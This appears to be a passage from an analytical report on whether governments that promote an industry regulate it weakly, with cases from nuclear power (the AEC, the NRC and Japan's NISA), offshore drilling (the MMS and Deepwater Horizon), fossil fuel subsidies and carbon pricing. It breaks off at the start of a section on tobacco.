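The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, published a report on the Idaho tests in July 1971 and challenged the interim criteria in licensing hearings. The AEC decided to settle the matter in one national hearing, which opened in January 1972. The group's main questioner was Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, and its main technical expert was the physicist Henry Kendall. Under threat of a lawsuit, the AEC released internal memos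 showing that many of its own specialists shared the critics' doubts.

Morris Rosen, who headed a branch of the AEC's reactor standards division, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had written to the task force four weeks before the criteria came out, arguing that nobody could predict the performance of emergency cooling well enough to base licences on it. Rosen later testified that the AEC was disregarding the advice of most of the knowledgeable people available to its regulators. By then the AEC had moved him to an advisory post away from emergency cooling, and Colmar had asked for a transfer. Rosen said that one had to consider the move a promotion, but that if such things happened often, "you'd have to wonder".

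Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, reluctantly raised a hand when a lawyer asked whether any member disagreed with the official testimony. Lauben explained that if one variable in the calculations were 20 percent lower, which was within the measurement uncertainty, systems that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed but conceded that Lauben understood that part of the problem better. An Oak Ridge metallurgist, P. L. Rittenhouse, read out the names of 28 colleagues who had reservations.

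The most direct evidence that promotion interfered with safety concerned Shaw's division. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office reviewed the contractor's reports before publication, and that the contractor had to cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real emergency systems. He said the office wanted to avoid answering the public's questions about nuclear safety. Shaw accepted the word "censoring", with reservations, and defended the practice as a way to keep speculation out of official reports. The contractor later moved Haire to another job and denied that the testimony was the reason. Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, could protect staff whom Shaw disliked only by moving them to work that Shaw did not control.

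Some details count in the AEC's favour. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in August 1971, telephoned Weinberg to ask that Oak Ridge's scientists testify "fully and without reservation". The critics complained that the hearing board would not let them question the expert reactor safeguards committee, but the committee itself did not want to appear. Its chairman, Siess (1972), explained to Schlesinger in the letter *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* that the committee preferred to advise the public only through written reports that all its members could support.

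It would be hard to prove that these transfers were reprisals, but Shaw admitted that he controlled the reports. Although the regulators in Bethesda had their own office and director, an official whose job was to develop reactors could still decide what the safety researchers told them.

### The AEC's defence

The AEC maintained that its critics exaggerated. Its regulators took the Idaho results seriously but expected to resolve the technical questions soon, and they thought the small model revealed no basic flaw in existing designs. They also pointed to the cautious assumptions they used in judging applications and the low odds that any reactor would ever need its emergency system.

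The hearing ran for 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. At the end, most reactor manufacturers asked for weaker criteria, while Kendall and Ford argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing the reactors at all. In December 1973 the commissioners adopted slightly stricter rules that their own staff had proposed. Walker describes the changes as small but important, while Kendall called them largely "cosmetic". Petitioners later argued in federal court that reactors were unsafe, partly because of their emergency cooling, but the judges upheld the Commission's refusal to act (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). American courts usually defer to agencies on technical questions, so the ruling is only modest evidence that the AEC's engineering was sound.

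In autumn 1972, before the hearing had finished, the AEC told its licensing boards to ignore the cooling question and proceed with seventeen new plants, which it described as badly needed and safe enough. Kendall concluded that the AEC had held the hearing mainly to keep the question out of individual licensing cases. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* predicted that by about 1976 the country would depend on so many reactors that closing them would be too disruptive even after a catastrophe. This is a time inconsistency problem, and the AEC was making it worse by licensing plants before it had settled their safety rules.

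The AEC was also sometimes stricter than the industry wanted. In June 1971 it proposed cutting the limit on radioactive releases from plants in normal operation by a factor of about one hundred, despite protests from companies and many radiation specialists. Most plants were already releasing less than 3 percent of the old limit, however, so the change cost them little. The AEC resisted more when a rule could delay licences. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". Schlesinger chose not to appeal, and that October he told an industry meeting that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's battles and would act as a referee.

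In May 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took research on the safety of ordinary reactors away from Shaw, who resigned within weeks. Trade journalists reported that safety researchers in Idaho were "dancing in the streets". The commissioners had corrected one of the worst effects of their dual role while they still held it, but only after a public scandal, and the Joint Committee had refused the same reform a year earlier.

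### What the 1974 split changed

By then, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Our History*, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. According to Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration both opened on January 19, 1975. The latter took over the AEC's promotional work and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

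The NRC kept the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules. The main change was that its commissioners had the last word on safety and no duty to develop reactors. They used this freedom at least once in a way the AEC might not have. In 1972 the AEC commissioned a study of the odds of a severe accident. The final version, published in 1975, presented nuclear power as much less risky than fires, dam failures and other hazards. After outside scientists criticised the comparison, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

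Two months later, on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow from the emergency cooling system to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and by one estimate 14 or 15 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. The emergency system worked once the operators stopped restricting its flow, which supports the AEC's side of the earlier dispute. But the AEC and the NRC had both concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe and paid little attention to small failures and human error. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and warned the operators.

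The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, and it recommended restructuring the agency. Congress's auditors at the GAO reached a similar view of the NRC's first five years in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: More Aggressive Leadership Needed*. When the NRC assessed the presidential commission's proposals, it supported ending the requirement that the expert committee review every licence application, but opposed letting the committee intervene in hearings. In both cases it considered whether the change would benefit the nuclear industry as well as itself. Four years after the split, officials with no duty to promote nuclear power were still taking the industry's interest into account. Staff habits may explain this, but any agency that regulates a single industry may come to think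 this way.

The NRC changed much more after the accident than after the split. It wrote new requirements for training and testing operators, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, set up an office to study malfunctions, and made each utility plan to evacuate people within ten miles. It issued no operating licences for new plants until February 1980. Because the larger changes followed the accident, it is hard to say how much the split achieved. An agency that still had both duties might also have reacted to the accident, as the AEC did to the cooling scandal. However, its commissioners would have had more reason to limit the changes, because they would also have been responsible for the growth of nuclear power.

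### Did the NRC become too strict?

Some supporters of nuclear power think the split went too far. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, describes the end of the AEC as a turning point in the industry's development. Their reasoning mirrors the example of the minister with a loan. Suppose a plant has a defect that would cause 10 million in expected harm, and closing the plant would cost 20 million. A neutral regulator would leave it open. A regulator who answers only for accidents would close it, at a net loss to society of 10 million. Nobody blames the NRC for plants that companies never build, or for coal smoke deaths that those plants might have prevented.

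American utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978 and cancelled many they had already ordered. The cost of the plants they finished rose steeply, partly because of new safety requirements imposed during construction. But the timing does not clearly show that the split of the AEC caused these problems. The average wait for a construction permit had already grown from about a year in 1965 to over 18 months in 1970, when the AEC was still promoting nuclear power and had reason to issue permits quickly. Utilities were cancelling plants before Three Mile Island, at a time of high interest rates and slowing demand for electricity. State governments caused some of the worst delays. New York refused to help plan an evacuation around the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to run it.

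The NRC also did more for the industry than its critics acknowledge. Massachusetts refused to plan for an accident at the Seabrook plant, just over the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC adopted a rule that let it accept the utility's plan instead, and it then licensed the plant. It also proposed to replace the two-step licensing process with a single step.

Some of the later expense may have come from the AEC's leniency. If a regulator approves a design before determining whether its safety systems work, the owner may later have to rebuild parts of the plant. The AEC permitted construction of 38 reactors larger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek reactor between 1963, when a utility ordered it, and 1969, when it started up. The AEC's haste also reduced public support for the industry. By 1971, Walker writes, disputes over cooling, waste heat, radiation and the environment had eroded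 confidence in the AEC's commitment to safety.

### Japan's regulator inside the promoting ministry

Japan kept promotion and regulation closer together for much longer than the United States did. From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated reactor safety from within the economy ministry. Another agency of the ministry promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry during their careers. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the prime minister's Cabinet Office was supposed to check NISA's work, but it had few staff and little enforcement power.

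On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami of about 14 or 15 metres flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Carrigan notes that within weeks people were arguing about Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, much as Americans had argued about their offshore drilling regulator a year before.

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission on the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission interviewed more than a thousand people and reported in July 2012. It concluded that the accident was foreseeable and preventable, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that TEPCO and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level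 of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but gave it no specific instructions.

The warnings were fairly precise. In 2002 a government earthquake panel judged that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along that part of the coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this forecast to calculate a possible wave of 15.7 metres. The site was 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for more study, and TEPCO gave NISA the figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

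The parliamentary commission called the relationship between regulators and utilities regulatory capture. The utilities knew far more than the officials who supervised them, and the officials asked what the utilities wanted before writing new rules. In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission considered requiring plants to prepare for a long loss of power, but decided against it after asking the utilities to help write the justification. This case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof than most claims of capture do, because the parliamentary commission documented the industry's part in a specific decision against a safety rule. The commission's finding is weaker evidence that the dual role caused the capture, since the utilities' expertise and lobbying would have given them an advantage over a regulator in any ministry.

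Another inquiry, by a cabinet-appointed committee under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, instead stressed that neither TEPCO nor the regulators had ever seriously planned for a disaster on this scale, and that the response was confused. TEPCO's own investigators said in June 2012 that the wave was beyond anything the company could have expected. That October, the company conceded that it could have prepared better and that it had feared new precautions would alarm the public and lead to demands to shut its plants.

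Whether a stricter NISA would have prevented the meltdowns is also in dispute. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not owe damages to people who had fled. The majority reasoned that a sea wall built to the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. One judge dissented, arguing that the government could also have required watertight rooms for the electrical equipment. The majority's argument holds only if NISA would have ordered just a wall.

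### A new regulator and a state-owned utility

In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the Authority belongs administratively to the environment ministry. Parliament also restricted the return of the Authority's staff to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2013 the Authority issued much stricter standards for both existing and new plants. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024.

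In July 2012 the government took control of TEPCO to keep the company from collapsing under the cost of compensating victims. To earn that money back, TEPCO needed its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the largest in the world by capacity. In 2021 inspectors found that the plant's intruder alarms had been out of order and that a worker had entered the control room with a colleague's pass. The Nuclear Regulation Authority barred TEPCO from running the plant for more than two and a half years. Because the ban was costly to the government, it is good evidence that the safety rules were credible.

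The Authority has been firm in other cases. It refused to extend a deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities, and a reactor at the Sendai plant had to shut down in March 2020 because its owner missed the date. In November 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because the operator of the Tsuruga plant could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. The operator had earlier rewritten geological records that it submitted for the review.

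These decisions fit the view that separation improves enforcement, but public anger after Fukushima also made leniency politically dangerous. A better test came in 2023, as the anger faded and energy prices rose. Parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating lives out of the Authority's law and into one that the economy ministry administers. Owners no longer have to count time that a reactor spent shut for safety reviews, so some reactors can run more than 60 years after they first started. Four of the Authority's five commissioners accepted the change. The fifth, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against it and said that it did not improve safety. The government weakened the general limit, but the Authority must still approve the condition of each ageing reactor and can refuse.

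### The NRC gets a duty not to obstruct

The United States has recently moved the other way. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that its work would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Act also cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews. It did not repeal the NRC's safety duties or direct the agency to promote reactors. The new mission statement, which the commissioners approved in January 2025, describes protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use" of nuclear technology.

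President Trump went further in May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300. He ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications to build and run new reactors within 18 months. In 1970, the AEC took longer than that, on average, to issue a construction permit alone. Trump also told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, which the agency had defended as recently as 2021. And he told it to reduce the work of its expert committee on reactor safeguards to the minimum the law requires. That committee had objected to the Lake Erie reactor and first warned about meltdowns in large plants.

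Other measures affected the NRC's independence. In February 2025 Trump had ordered independent agencies to submit their important rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson. The 1974 Act allows a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said the president had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations are more effective when their leaders work toward the same goals.

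Supporters of these changes argue that the NRC had come to consider the risks of reactors but ignore their benefits. In the order, Trump compared the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that had entered commercial operation. The comparison gives the NRC too much of the blame, because utilities had also stopped ordering reactors for financial reasons. Large majorities of both parties still supported the ADVANCE Act, including many legislators who would not have backed the order.

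The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had challenged the AEC in 1971, warned that the Act's new mission would push the NRC back towards promotion. Trump's order justifies that warning more than the Act does. The Act tells commissioners to avoid unnecessary limits, but they can still refuse an unsafe design. The order set a deadline of November 2026 for the final rules, which makes it harder to wait for an experiment like the one in Idaho, and a commissioner who fears dismissal has a reason not to insist on one. During a later lapse in federal funding, the NRC announced on its website that it had stopped normal operations but would continue work on health and safety and "essential progress" on the activities in the order.

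## Do governments that support oil, gas and coal enforce their safety and climate rules less?

Whether governments enforce safety rules for fossil fuels and whether they enforce climate rules are separate questions that need different evidence. A drilling safety rule protects workers and the sea without limiting how much oil a company can sell, while a climate rule is meant to cut how much fuel people burn. A government that relies on royalties therefore usually loses more by enforcing a climate rule than by enforcing a drilling rule.

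### One well, one agency

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed for the Macondo well, which the Deepwater Horizon was drilling when it exploded, and oversaw the drilling. BP won the lease at an MMS auction in March 2008 with a bid of about $34 million. The lease gave BP ten years to look for oil, in return for a yearly rent and a royalty on anything it sold. Federal law gave MMS thirty days to decide on BP's exploration plan, and the agency approved it without a detailed environmental review. MMS engineers approved the drilling permit and later changes to the well's design, and MMS inspectors checked the rig.

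The agency did this work with about 1,600 employees across more than 40 million acres of leases. It collected about $13 billion a year, nearly all of the Interior Department's income.

By April 20, 2010, BP was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. The crew was sealing the well so that another rig could come later to produce the oil. The cement at the bottom failed to hold back the gas, the crew misread a pressure test, and an explosion killed eleven people.

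### What the presidential commission found

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling in May 2010. In January 2011 the commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, by Halliburton, which supplied the cement, and by Transocean, which owned the rig. It also concluded that regulators had not kept up with the industry's move into deep water.

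The agency was short of staff. The number of producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. When the rig exploded, the MMS had about 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf, nearly the same number as in 1985. Its budget had reached its lowest point in 1996, just as companies were expanding into deep water.

The MMS was also short of expertise. It could not match oil company salaries, and almost half of the inspectors whom an Interior Department board surveyed after the spill thought they had received too little training. The agency took many of its technical rules from the American Petroleum Institute, which writes standards for the industry and also lobbies for it. Those rules did not require the pressure test that the Macondo crew misread, or explain how to carry one out. Four days before the explosion, BP asked to set a cement plug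 unusually deep in the well, and the MMS agreed in less than 90 minutes.

The agency faced several pressures to approve. Congress had set the thirty-day limit, and each day of delay cost BP about $1 million. Carrigan notes that some of the agency's scientists thought leasing officials gave too little weight to their warnings about environmental risks. In 2003 the White House opposed the agency's attempt to make companies report more warning signs, such as surges of gas into a well. The agency had considered requiring formal safety management systems since 1991 but still did not require them in April 2010.

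The commission thought that raising revenue had become the agency's dominant objective. One of the commission's co-chairmen called the MMS "certainly outgunned and possibly captured". Those two problems call for different remedies, since an outgunned agency mostly needs money and engineers. With 60 inspectors, even an agency that had no duty to promote drilling would have missed a great deal. But the shortage of inspectors may have come from a dual role in Congress, which received billions of dollars a year through the MMS and chose not to spend more of it on inspections.

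From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, according to commission figures cited by Weaver, a law professor. The commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dual role, because the regulators also used different methods. European regulators generally made each company show that its own installation was safe, while the MMS checked installations against a set list of requirements. Norway's government also owns most of the country's largest oil company but leaves safety to a separate regulator, so a large state stake can coexist with a good safety record.

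### Did the agency's structure make it lax?

Carrigan's study of the MMS tests one part of the usual explanation, that collecting revenue made the agency lax about safety. The answer depends on how Interior Secretary James Watt set up the agency in 1982. The US Geological Survey had collected royalties badly, so Watt gave the new agency a separate revenue division. The Survey had also shared offshore work with the Bureau of Land Management, and the two had failed to coordinate leasing with safety. Watt therefore put leasing and safety together in the agency's other division, although those jobs also conflict.

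Carrigan tested the claim that revenue collection crowded out safety by checking whether the agency's revenue division had gained money or attention at the expense of its offshore division. Most of the evidence, which came from the two divisions' budgets from 1983 to 2009 and the subjects on which Congress questioned the agency's staff, contradicted the claim. For most of the agency's history, its problems were mainly in collecting revenue, and Carrigan attributes them to poor coordination between the two divisions. For example, checking a royalty payment requires information from the offshore division about how much oil was produced.

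This finding removes much of the blame from royalty collection, but not from leasing. Carrigan concludes that because the offshore division handled both leasing and safety, it could put development first when politicians and the public wanted more drilling, as they often did. In 1995 Congress passed the Deepwater Royalty Relief Act, which excused companies from paying royalties on some of the oil from new deepwater leases. Congress came close to abolishing the MMS at about that time, according to a review of Carrigan's book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. The agency's leaders could protect it by leasing more seabed and bringing in more money.

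In the 1995 Act, Congress gave up royalties to encourage drilling, which doesn't fit well with the idea that revenue drove the agency's choices. Lawmakers seem to have wanted more production even when it brought in less money per barrel. They could have put the same pressure on a separate safety agency through its budget and the choice of its leaders. Carrigan argues that people overrated the role of conflicting goals in the Gulf disaster and overlooked the need for coordination, but does not claim that those goals played no part.

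### What the split changed

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency to be split two days before Obama created the commission, though environmental groups often credit the commission with the idea, as in NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. The commission wanted to go further and proposed a safety agency within the Interior Department whose director would serve a fixed term, to protect the office from politics. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which Salazar created, had its own director, but without a fixed term, so each new president could choose its head.

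Offshore rules did become stricter. The government made safety management systems compulsory in late 2010, and in 2016 the new bureau tightened the rules on blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to close a well in an emergency. It relaxed some of those rules in 2019 under President Trump and tightened some of them again in 2023 under President Biden. The bureau was separate from leasing the whole time, so the change of president explains these reversals better than the agency's structure does.

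*Oil and Gas Management* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, described key challenges that remained after the reorganisation. In 2016 the GAO concluded that restructuring the safety bureau had not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. American waters have had no spill on the scale of Macondo since 2010, but they also had none in the decades before it.

### The 2026 merger

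In July 2026 the Trump administration put leasing and safety back together. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, combines the bureaus responsible for each under one director. Royalties stay in a separate office.

Burgum's main argument is about coordination. The two bureaus had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, and both worked from the same regional offices. Together they oversaw nearly 2,000 leases and 1,300 structures and carried out about 12,000 inspections a year. The order leaves existing safety regulations in force. It also attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to the companies and says the MMS's organisation was not a root cause. This account is selective, because the commission blamed the companies but also called for "fundamental reform" of the regulators' structure.

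If Carrigan is right, the order removes the more important of the two separations and keeps the other. But leasing and safety are also the jobs that most need to share knowledge, which is why Watt combined them in 1982. The effect will depend partly on the internal barriers the new agency sets up. Burgum gave its director nine months to establish clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, so the results are not yet known.

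Senior Democrats in Congress asked the GAO to investigate the merger two days before Burgum signed the order (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). The loss of staff may matter more than the merger. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reported that both bureaus had lost scores of employees and that the administration wanted to cut the merged agency's funding while its work grew. If inspections get worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the loss of staff was the cause.

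In August 2026 the department proposed loosening the Obama administration's rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, as Schuler (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. The proposal came from the merged agency less than a month after its creation, but this is weak evidence against the merger because the first Trump administration proposed relaxing the same rules in 2020, when separate bureaus handled leasing and safety.

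### Two meanings of "subsidy"

Climate policy needs a different kind of evidence, because most governments have no single agency that both sells fuel and limits emissions. Usually a finance or energy ministry subsidises fuel while another ministry tries to reduce its use.

Estimates of the subsidies differ greatly because they measure different things. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counts an explicit subsidy when people pay less for fuel than it costs to supply, and an implicit subsidy when the price leaves out ordinary sales tax or the damage from burning the fuel, such as air pollution and global warming.

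Suppose a litre of petrol costs $0.80 to supply and does $0.40 of damage, and the government holds the price at $0.70. Leaving sales tax aside, the explicit subsidy is $0.10 and the implicit subsidy is $0.40. If the government ends the explicit subsidy, the price rises to $0.80, but the IMF still counts the $0.40 implicit subsidy.

The IMF estimated fossil fuel subsidies at $7 trillion in 2022, or about 7 percent of the world's output, but only $1.3 trillion of that was explicit. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, counts only the gap between what consumers pay and the market price. By that measure, subsidies passed $1 trillion for the first time in 2022 and fell to about $620 billion in 2023.

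Much of that fall happened because fuel became cheaper. If a government fixes the price of petrol at $0.70 and the supply cost drops from $1.00 to $0.80, the subsidy falls from $0.30 to $0.10 without any change in policy. The subsidy will rise again when oil prices rise.

The IMF's larger figure shows how far prices are from covering the damage, but it can't show that support weakens climate rules. It counts the lack of a carbon tax as an implicit subsidy, so large subsidies and weak carbon taxes would go together partly by definition, and only explicit support can be tested as a possible cause.

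### What a fuel subsidy does to a carbon price

A government can tax carbon while subsidising fuel. The OECD therefore publishes a "net effective carbon rate", which adds up carbon taxes, the price of emission permits and fuel taxes, and subtracts subsidies that lower the price of fuel. The World Bank has a similar measure, the "total carbon price".

Burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A carbon tax of $50 a tonne therefore adds 13.5 cents to a litre. If the government also subsidises diesel by 8 cents a litre, it is paying drivers about $30 for each tonne they emit:

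0.08 ÷ 0.0027 ≈ 30

The law still sets the tax at $50 a tonne, but the net price is about $20. With a subsidy of 20 cents a litre, the net price would be about −$24, so the government would be rewarding emissions overall.

In 2022, for example, Germany had a national carbon price of €30 a tonne, which added about 7 cents to a litre of petrol. From June to August, the government cut the ordinary fuel tax on petrol by about 30 cents a litre, roughly four times as much, to help drivers with high prices. The official carbon price did not change, but the two taxes combined fell from about €300 to about €180 per tonne of carbon dioxide. These totals overstate the charge on carbon, because part of any fuel tax pays for roads.

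The German government then changed the carbon price too, postponing by a year the rise to €35 that the law had scheduled for 2023. Kydland and Prescott expected governments to break promises such as a rising carbon price when keeping them became painful. Late in 2023, however, Germany's constitutional court struck down €60 billion of planned borrowing, and the government returned to its original schedule, with a price of €45 in 2024. A government that depends on carbon revenue has a reason to enforce the carbon price, whereas dependence on royalties is a reason not to.

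Some kinds of support do more harm than others. The European Union has given many factories free emission permits. If a permit sells for €70, a factory that got its permits free can earn €70 by cutting its emissions by a tonne and selling the spare permit, so it still has an incentive to cut. A fuel subsidy directly reduces that incentive. But free permits can keep a dirty plant open if the owner would lose them by closing it.

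These measures mostly leave out tax breaks for drilling, because those tax breaks change how much oil companies produce but barely affect what drivers pay. *Effect of Subsidies to Fossil Fuel Companies on United States Crude Oil Production* (Erickson and colleagues, 2017) estimates that at an oil price of $50 a barrel, nearly half of the undeveloped American oil fields it studied were profitable only because of subsidies. At higher prices, companies would have drilled most of those fields anyway.

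### The G20's promise

In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies "over the medium term". They did not define either phrase. Each government decided which of its subsidies were inefficient, and several reported that they had none. Britain argues that it has no fossil fuel subsidies, because it does not count tax relief for oil and gas producers as a subsidy.

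The G20 later added voluntary reviews in which pairs of countries examined each other's subsidies, starting with China and the United States in 2016. No country faced a penalty for failing to act. Also in 2016, the smaller G7 set a deadline of 2025 for its members. In July 2025 the United States increased its support for fossil fuels by cutting the minimum royalty on new federal oil leases and creating a tax credit for coal used in steelmaking.

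The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research group that campaigns against fossil fuel subsidies, calculated in *Fanning the Flames* (2023) that G20 governments provided a record $1.4 trillion in support for fossil fuels in 2022. This included about $1 trillion in subsidies, $322 billion in investment by state-owned companies and $50 billion in loans from public banks. The total combines money that governments gave away with money they may get back. There was also an energy crisis that year, and governments were mainly trying to protect households.

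Some governments did cut their fuel subsidies. India stopped controlling the price of diesel in October 2014, and Indonesia ended most of its petrol subsidy in January 2015. Both acted while oil prices were falling, so drivers hardly noticed. When prices rose again, Indonesia's government held fuel prices down, and by 2022 it had budgeted about 500 trillion rupiah, more than $30 billion, for energy subsidies and compensation. Ecuador's government ended its fuel subsidies in 2019 but brought them back within two weeks, after violent protests.

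In these cases, the people who resisted were drivers and poorer households, who would have paid more immediately and didn't trust the government to compensate them. That doesn't look much like capture by oil companies. *Political Leadership Has Limited Impact on Fossil Fuel Taxes and Subsidies* (Martínez-Álvarez et al., 2022) found that new leaders of any kind rarely changed petrol taxes much, which suggests that the obstacle lasts longer than the preferences of whoever is in office.

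### Planned production and climate targets

Governments also support fossil fuels by planning to extract more of them. *The Production Gap Report 2025*, by the Stockholm Environment Institute and two other research groups, compared climate targets with the plans of 20 large producers. Together, these governments planned to produce 120 percent more coal, oil and gas in 2030 than would be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and 77 percent more than would be consistent with 2°C. The gap for 1.5°C had widened from 110 percent in the 2023 edition.

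Nearly all of these governments have signed the Paris Agreement, but a government that expected every country to meet its targets would have little reason to plan for so much output. The gap is therefore some evidence that governments do not find the targets fully credible, although actual output may differ from the plans and some of the fuel may never be sold.

This evidence is less informative about whether government support weakens each country's own climate rules. Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore platforms since 1991 while encouraging companies to look for more oil. Customers burn most of that oil abroad, where Norwegian rules don't apply. An exporter can therefore have strict climate rules at home and lose little of its income from oil.

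### Do countries with more at stake have weaker climate rules?

*The Political Economy of Carbon Pricing* (Dolphin, Pollitt and Newbery, 2020) found that places with more coal in their electricity supply and more heavy industry were less likely to adopt a carbon price, and that those that adopted one set it lower. This correlation has at least three possible explanations that don't require state support. The industry may lobby against the price, voters may fear losing jobs, or the price may cost more where people burn more coal.

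Progress on petrol taxes is hard to measure because counting countries and averaging over litres sold can give opposite results. *Global Progress and Backsliding on Gasoline Taxes and Subsidies* (Ross, Hazlett and Mahdavi, 2017) tracked prices in most of the world's countries from 2003 to 2015. Net taxes rose in 83 countries and fell in 46, but the average tax on a litre sold worldwide fell by about 13 percent because consumption grew fastest where taxes were low.

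Better evidence would come from a single country that changed its support for fossil fuels while the rest of its politics stayed the same. Such cases are rare, since governments usually cut subsidies in a budget crisis or after an election. Subsidies for clean energy may also build support for climate rules, which is another reason to distinguish between kinds of state support for energy.

### What investors expect

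Share prices are one way to measure a rule's credibility, because investors lose money if they misjudge whether governments will enforce it. If investors expect governments to enforce strict climate policy, they should pay less for shares in companies whose coal or oil would become worthless.

Atanasova and Schwartz (2019), in *Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves and Firm Value*, studied 679 North American oil companies from 1999 to 2018. Companies whose undeveloped reserves grew tended to have lower values, especially when the reserves were in countries with strict climate policies. This suggests that investors didn't dismiss climate rules entirely, but the study can't rule out other explanations, such as companies overspending on finding expensive oil.

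Studies of emissions and share returns disagree more sharply. *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) found that American companies with higher emissions earned higher returns, as if investors demanded compensation for the risk of climate policy. *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* (Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) found that this pattern came mostly from emissions that data companies had estimated, and that it disappeared with figures the firms had disclosed. Neither study measures state support, so neither can show whether investors discount climate rules because of it.

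A small discount is ambiguous because investors may doubt that the government will act or may expect it to compensate them. Suppose a coal plant is worth €1 billion and investors see a 50 percent chance that the government will close it. If they expect no compensation, they should value the plant at €500 million. If they expect the government to repay 80 percent of the loss, they should value it at €900 million. Someone who ignored compensation would infer from the €900 million price that investors saw only a 10 percent chance of closure.

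In 2015 Germany's economy ministry proposed a levy on old, polluting power stations, then replaced it with a plan to pay the owners to close some of their lignite plants. It later became doubtful whether European state aid rules would allow the payments. *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations* (Sen and von Schickfus, 2020) tracked the utilities' share prices through each stage and found that they fell significantly only when the compensation came into doubt. Investors evidently believed that the plants might close, but had assumed that taxpayers would bear the cost.

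This evidence comes closest to showing that expected support changes how investors respond to a climate rule, though it covers only a few companies and one policy. It was reasonable for the investors to expect support. When Germany passed its coal phase-out law in 2020, the government promised the two main lignite companies €4.35 billion. The payment made the law easier to pass, but it also gave owners of other polluting plants a reason to wait for an offer before closing them.

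## How have governments that profit from tobacco regulated smoking?

Reactor and drilling accidents are so rare that a weak regulator can look successful for decades. Tobacco kills people every year, and governments can count how many people smoke, so it is easier to see whether a government's interest in the industry affects the outcome. Governments have supported tobacco by raising the price of leaf, subsidising growers and owning cigarette companies, and nearly all of them tax it. An effective smoking rule reduces a government's income from tobacco sales, much as an effective climate rule reduces the income of a government that depends on oil royalties.

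### A support that raised the price of leaf

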